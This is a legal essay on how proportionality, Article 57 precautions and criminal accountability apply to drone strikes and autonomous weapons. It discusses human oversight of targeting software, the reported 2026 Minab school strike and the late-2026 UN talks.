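Gillard's position on remote harm is closer to Henderson and Reece's than their emphasis suggests, since both rely on what the attacker can foresee. They differ more over consequences other than death, injury or damage. Gillard accepts that the Protocol does not list displacement, but would give more weight to destroying an inhabited home than a deserted one, because it drives people out. This is a sensible way to recognise a serious harm without adding to the treaty's list. It would not help with fear alone,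 or with the enclave in Mostar before anyone fell ill.

The exclusion of "a mere possibility" should be applied more carefully than it usually is. Suppose an attack on a power station has a one-in-ten chance of stopping a water plant and thereby killing 200 people. An attacker who leaves out every unlikely event counts no deaths, while one who multiplies the deaths by their probability counts 20. The second method is better because commanders don't ignore a military advantage just for being uncertain. It also prevents an attacker from ignoring a large risk by dividing it into many small ones.

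### Could a machine make the judgement?

In 2012, Backstrom and Henderson wrote that they knew of no weapon that checked for civilians near its target. They thought programming a machine to judge proportionality was beyond the technology of the time. But they suggested that a system might learn to do it as a junior officer does, and that commanders might gradually come to trust it as it gained experience.

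Maciek Zając, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, divides the task into estimating the collateral damage, assessing the anticipated military advantage, and deciding whether the damage would be excessive.

Machines are best suited to estimating the damage. Software that detects people in camera images is now widely sold, and a computer can combine its results with a model of a warhead's blast. The computer will still miss a family in a cellar unless it has other information. But armed forces can at least compare its estimates with what they later find on the ground, and correct the software.

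Military advantage is harder to judge because it depends on the commander's plan. When a weapon finds a lone tank, the image does not show whether the tank is guarding tomorrow's crossing point or has broken down. Someone could supply the plan, or assign a value to each type of target before launch, but that value may be wrong an hour later.

Wagner's objection concerns the last step, the decision about what is excessive. Backstrom and Henderson cite a 2011 article of his as concluding that autonomous systems will never be able to comply with proportionality. Wagner is more guarded in his 2012 chapter. He argues that such weapons could be used lawfully "only in the rarest of circumstances", but also writes that it "remains to be seen" whether anyone can program them to comply. *Wagner on Robotic Autonomy in the Battlespace* (2013), a summary of one of his articles, limits the conclusion to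 "current technology".

He argues that there is no single set of proportionality assessments to program, since commanders may reach different conclusions. But if the law accepts a range of reasonable answers from people, a machine only has to stay within that range. Wagner has a better point about timing. People have to make the value judgements for an autonomous weapon in advance, when they write the software, and he asks whose judgements these will be. Armed forces already do something similar when a headquarters sets the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs senior approval. Unlike a missile out of radio contact, though, an officer who sees something unforeseen can ask for new instructions.

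In 2012, programming a judgement mostly meant writing rules for it. Current AI models learn from examples, and can read a description of a planned strike, set out the considerations on each side and give a reasoned answer in ordinary language. A machine could now almost certainly produce a proportionality assessment, but the problem is how to show that its assessments are good.

The comparison with a junior officer is weak here because training needs examples of right and wrong answers, and the courts have supplied very few. A system trained on commanders' past decisions would learn to accept whatever harm those commanders tolerated. Experience in the field would not correct that judgment. Investigators can measure the error if the system predicts two deaths and a strike kills six, but nothing that happens afterwards can show whether it was right to accept two deaths in an attack on a bridge.

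A practical test would be to give the same invented cases to the machine and to several panels of experienced commanders and humanitarian lawyers from different countries. Where nearly all of them agreed, the machine's answer would have to match theirs. Where they were divided, it would have to pass the decision to a person or refrain from attacking. Such a test would make the idea of trusting a system by degrees somewhat more concrete, though it would measure agreement with the panels and not whether the panels were right.

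Heller (2023) is more optimistic. He argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and feels no harmful emotions. Real soldiers suffer from bias, fear and fatigue, so in his view it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than humans do. His argument is persuasive for recognising targets and counting bystanders, where misperception and panic cause many mistakes. It is less persuasive for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, because even a perfectly calm observer would have no common unit for comparing the two.

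Others think the machine need not do the weighing. Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015) replies to two lawyers who disagreed about this. Sebastian Wuschka held that machines can never be entrusted with the assessment because they are not human. Rebecca Crootof answered that they need not make it, since the commander does so before deploying the weapon. Crootof's solution works well for a short flight against a known target in an empty area, and Zając likewise considers confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians. But if a weapon searches a town for six hours, the commander's estimate of who is nearby will be out of date long before it fires, and the duty to call off a disproportionate attack still applies.

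### When a commander relies on a machine's estimate

Many armed forces are more likely to give commanders software that estimates harm than to leave the proportionality judgement to a weapon. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, argued in 2025 that such decision-support systems can also undermine proportionality. She is concerned that their speed and reliance on numbers weaken the contextual human judgement that the reasonable-commander standard depends on, even though a person still makes the final decision.

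A commander can reasonably rely on an estimate without being able to repeat the work behind it, as commanders have always done with analysts. But a reasonable commander would want to know how often the source is wrong, and in what conditions. Suppose a system predicts two civilian deaths in a strike on an apartment block, but in tests it typically found only one in three of the people inside such buildings. A commander who knows this should plan on about six deaths, and not having asked should be no excuse for relying on the figure of two. If the armed force never measured the error, the commander has no good basis for relying on the system's figure in a crowded city.

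The standard could also change as the software spreads. If most commanders accept the machine's figure, doing so may come to seem reasonable simply because it is common. Courts could prevent this by asking what the commander did to check the figure. How much a commander can check depends partly on the system's design. An officer who sees only a number, as in the probabilities-only mode that Backstrom and Henderson imagined, has little to check it against. Good software could also make the standard more demanding. A commander who has a reliable tool for detecting civilians, but does not use it or ignores its warning, will find it harder to claim that civilian deaths were unexpected.

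## Precautions and responsibility when the attacker is distant or the weapon selects the target

Article 57 places its duties on people, clearly including a drone pilot on another continent, so the main legal disputes about drones concern where and against whom a state may fight. When a weapon selects its own targets, it is harder to say who had to take a given precaution and who is responsible for the result if nobody took it.

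### Attack from a distance

Henderson and Cavanagh (2014), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs)*, note that such aircraft have been part of warfare for over 150 years. Public interest grew with the targeted strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen, and Henderson and Cavanagh examine four questions about operations of this kind:

- *May a state act in self-defence against an armed group that is acting independently of any state?* The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", without saying who the attacker must be.
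- *May it use force against that group on a third state's territory?* The answer depends partly on how far a non-international armed conflict, in which at least one side is not a state, extends beyond the original fighting.
- *What is the status of a civilian who operates a drone in such a conflict?* A contractor who releases missiles is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, and so loses protection from attack while doing it.
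- *Must an attacker consider capturing a person before trying to kill them?* Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that forces may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities if they can use a less harmful means. Many military lawyers deny that the law of armed conflict contains any general rule of this kind.

Henderson and Cavanagh call their answers "preferred legal positions" and warn that presenting them as "the law" would be misleading. They generally favour the positions that better fit state practice. This is a respectable method, since practice helps create customary law. But on this subject it may give extra weight to the few states that carry out drone strikes and publish legal defences of them, and a state that stays silent has not necessarily agreed.

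Casey Maslen, writing in the same 2012 journal issue as Backstrom and Henderson, accepts that drone strikes on a battlefield may satisfy distinction and proportionality, but argues that strikes elsewhere will often violate fundamental human rights. If the law of armed conflict applies to a fighter wherever he goes, an attacker may kill him because he is a fighter. If it does not, human rights law generally allows killing him only to stop an imminent threat to life, and capture is usually the first option.

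### Self-defence when only the aircraft is at risk

Distance also removes self-defence, a familiar justification for opening fire. Backstrom and Henderson distinguish two legal grounds for killing in war. Under the law of armed conflict, a soldier may attack an enemy soldier, even one who is asleep, simply for being the enemy, provided the attacker has identified the target to the required standard. Under individual self-defence, a person may use lethal force against anyone who threatens his or her life, enemy or not. Briefings on rules of engagement therefore teach soldiers that they may return fire at someone they have not identified.

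A drone operator cannot usually rely on self-defence. If an unknown person shoots at the aircraft, the operator is in no danger, and self-defence generally would not make it legal to fire back only to protect equipment. The exception is when losing the equipment would directly endanger life, for example because troops on the ground depend on the drone to warn them of an ambush.

Backstrom and Henderson suggest another possible justification, which is that anyone who attacks military equipment during a war must arguably be either an enemy soldier or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, and the operator may attack both. But the attacker could be neither. A farmer may shoot at a drone over his house because he thinks thieves are using it to look for livestock, and soldiers on the operator's own side may shoot at it by mistake. Since the operator is risking only a machine, waiting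 to find out who is shooting is much less dangerous than it would be for a patrol under fire.

The lack of a crew also affects how an attacker assesses military advantage. Backstrom and Henderson accept that the attacker may consider the risk to its own forces in that assessment. They think the risk of losing equipment can also count, but clearly for less than the risk to civilian life. So a crewed aircraft might reasonably stay high to avoid missiles when a drone should fly lower for a better view of the target. They leave open whether an attack on an unmanned warship would entitle a state to use force in national self-defence, as an attack on a crewed warship may.

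### Applying Article 57 to autonomous weapons

In *Remote and autonomous warfare systems* (2017), Henderson, Liddy and Keane analyse how Article 57 might apply to autonomous weapons and how the law may hold the people who create or use them accountable for the outcomes. They conclude that the law of armed conflict does not currently ban remote or autonomous systems as means of warfare, although some methods of using them may violate it. They expect these systems to change what combatants do, but think lawyers are unlikely to have less to do.

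Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is lawful. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, points out that this standard is not absolute, but she would still expect an autonomous weapon to be able to show that it took all feasible precautions before and during an attack. It would be better to require this of the people who use the weapon, because they, not the weapon, have the legal duty.

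Attackers can take many of the precautions before launch. For example, a commander who sends a weapon to search a valley for rocket launchers can choose a small warhead, limit the search to an hour when the road is normally empty, and make sure that engineers have tested how the weapon responds to the vehicles local people drive. The commander may also be able to warn civilians, though a warning would often alert the launcher crews too.

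The duty to call off an attack is harder to satisfy in advance, because it applies only once a problem "becomes apparent". If the weapon has no radio link and cannot detect civilians, the problem may never become apparent to anyone, and a commander could argue that the duty never arose. The duty to take care in choosing weapons closes most of this loophole, because a commander who could have used a weapon with a link, and had no good reason not to, will find it hard to defend using one without.

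Designers had already considered such links by 2012. A note in *New capabilities in warfare* describes Fire Shadow, a British loitering missile whose operator could divert it or abort an attack that might cause excessive collateral damage. The article also discusses a miniature cruise missile proposed by the US Air Force that would search for a target and then either attack it or signal for permission. Backstrom and Henderson observe that signalling for permission greatly reduces the legal and engineering problems, but that a weapon used this way is not truly autonomous.

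Article 57 does not expressly require a person to approve each target, so its wording would allow a machine that performed the checks well enough to take part in a lawful attack. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one attack. A commander who sends a weapon into one valley for an hour seems to be deciding to attack particular launchers, but sending it to patrol a province for a week seems closer to letting it start attacks that nobody has planned. The commander's precautions at launch can hardly cover all of those attacks.

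### Narrow target lists

Backstrom and Henderson propose that a weapon be set to attack only some of the targets the law allows. A commander could limit automatic recognition to a short list of objects that are military by nature, such as mobile air-defence systems and surface-to-surface rocket launchers, and keep the list under review during the conflict. The weapon would not attack a house that enemy troops are using as a headquarters, although the house may be a lawful target. This limit gives up some military capability but makes recognition easier.

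With such a list, the weapon would also never attack ambulances, so it would not need to be programmed to recognise when an enemy's misuse has made them lose their protection. *New capabilities in warfare* acknowledges in a note that the weapon would still need this programming if the high-priority targets were ambulances that the enemy was using as mobile command posts.

This is probably the more dependable of their safeguards, because it does not rely on anyone being alert at the moment of attack. But it is limited to objects and is little help with a weapon that attacks people, because their status often depends on what they are doing. It also does not show whether civilians are standing beside the rocket launcher, so the commander still has to restrict where and when the weapon searches.

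### An operator who makes an independent check

The other safeguard is a human operator who watches the weapon remotely and can stop it. Backstrom and Henderson consider this useful only if the operator provides "a genuine review" and does not simply trust the system's output. If an icon marks a hostile target, the operator must do more than authorise the attack, for example by considering the data separately or looking for civilians in the target area.

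Information overload can defeat this safeguard even when the operator is conscientious. If a system proposes 40 targets an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, one operator can check only 12. The operator must delay the other 28, pass them to someone else, or approve them without a proper check, and in a fast campaign will be under strong pressure to approve them. Supervising a second weapon would leave the operator even less time for each target, though the rules may still require a human to approve every strike.

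Backstrom and Henderson suggest programming the software to recommend firing only when the target area is clear of non-military objects. Otherwise it could show how to hit the target without recommending an attack, which would remind the operator that other legal checks remain. But the software can establish that an area is clear only if it can detect civilians reliably. An operator who has already approved fifty targets may also start to treat a neutral display as a recommendation. Limiting the number of targets the system may propose in an hour to the number its operators can check would be a stronger measure.

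### Who could be liable, and who is guilty

Henderson's 2009 chapter "Who owns the bomb?" addresses the fact that many people may have contributed to a strike that goes wrong. With autonomous weapons, the contributors also include people whose work ended long before the attack.

If the weapon sent to find rocket launchers destroys a lorry carrying timber, the designer, legal reviewer, operator or commander could be responsible, depending on what each knew and could have prevented. The designer may have known that the weapon confused logs with launch tubes and concealed this. The legal reviewer may have approved it only for treeless country. The operator may have had a clear picture of the lorry but approved the attack without looking at it. The commander may have known about the reviewer's condition and sent the weapon into a logging district anyway.

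Backstrom and Henderson say the commander is responsible for taking appropriate precautions. They add that individual and state responsibility attaches to those who authorise the use of an autonomous weapon, however remote they are in time or space from the attack. But this does not make a commander automatically liable. They write that "in war, accidents happen" and that they are discussing "who could be found liable, not who is guilty". In the example, a commander who respected every condition and had good test results is still the right person to investigate, but the investigation may find that this commander did nothing wrong.

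Critics reply that the investigation may find the same about everyone. According to SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, a person may commit a war crime by developing or using an autonomous weapon intending to attack protected people or objects, or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. If the designer overlooked the confusion with timber lorries, the commander trusted the test report and the operator had no picture, nobody had that intent or knowledge. A court cannot hold the machine responsible either. A thesis chapter published by Leiden University, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Criminal Law*, states the underlying principle that people are criminally responsible only for their own acts or those of their agents.

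Lawyers call this the "accountability gap". McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, discusses arguments that it will exist in many scenarios in which civilians are unlawfully killed. Her subtitle is "Putting the Cart before the Horse". There are several replies to the objection:

- *Human error leaves the same gap.* A bomber crew that reasonably mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher commits no war crime either. Criminal law has never provided a culprit for every wrongful death in war.
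- *Recklessness may be enough.* In the *Galić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a "wilful" attack on civilians can include a reckless one, though not a merely negligent one. A commander who knew that a weapon often hit lorries, and released it on a busy road, could be guilty on that approach. The International Criminal Court's statute generally asks for intent and knowledge, which are harder to prove.
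- *Commanders can be liable for failing to control their subordinates.* This helps if an operator commits a crime and the commander ignores it. It does not help if only the machine went wrong, because a machine cannot commit a crime.
- *The state is responsible as well.* SIPRI notes that a violation by an agent of the state, in developing or using such a weapon, could in theory engage the state's responsibility. Nobody has to prove that an individual had a guilty mind.

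These replies show that the gap is narrower than critics often suggest, but some of it remains. Automation can divide a serious failure into many small ones, none bad enough to count as reckless. State responsibility covers such cases in principle, but victims can seldom enforce it in court. Armed forces could reduce the problem by naming the person who must check each fact an attack depends on before each use of the weapon. That person would then find it harder to claim ignorance, and a military court could punish a failure to check as neglect of duty even if it was not a war crime.

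### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed at least 123 children, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting. The planners had used Maven, an intelligence platform made by the American company Palantir. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, so the case bears directly on how people oversee a targeting system and only indirectly on how they would oversee a weapon that fires by itself.

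凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports from September, gives the most detail about the causes. According to US officials, analysts had identified the site as military years earlier. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

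The causes are still in dispute. An investigation began in March, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

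If the September reports are right, Minab supports Backstrom and Henderson's demand for a genuine review, because anyone who looked closely at a recent picture of the site would have had reason to stop. But an operator who thinks independently still needs independent information. A careful officer who checked the target against the main database would have found the same outdated entry and approved the strike with more confidence.

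The reports also describe a check that nobody treated as their own job. Some staff left it to the software, but the company says it was never the software's task. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer thinks the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. However, bad records have caused mistaken strikes without any AI, and until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell how much Maven contributed. Newsweek reports that the system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams probably worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on Minab, but it does suggest how much checking was needed.

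### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to start negotiating an agreement by the end of 2026. Before a conference in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to act now to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

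The proposal failed, and on 21 November the conference agreed only to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language.

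Henderson and colleagues' 2017 conclusion that the law does not ban autonomous weapons as such therefore still holds. A future accord requiring human control would also have to specify what the human must do. If pressing a button every 86 seconds were enough, the accord would add little to the protection Article 57 already gives.

The conference takes decisions by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Supporters of binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined the mine ban.
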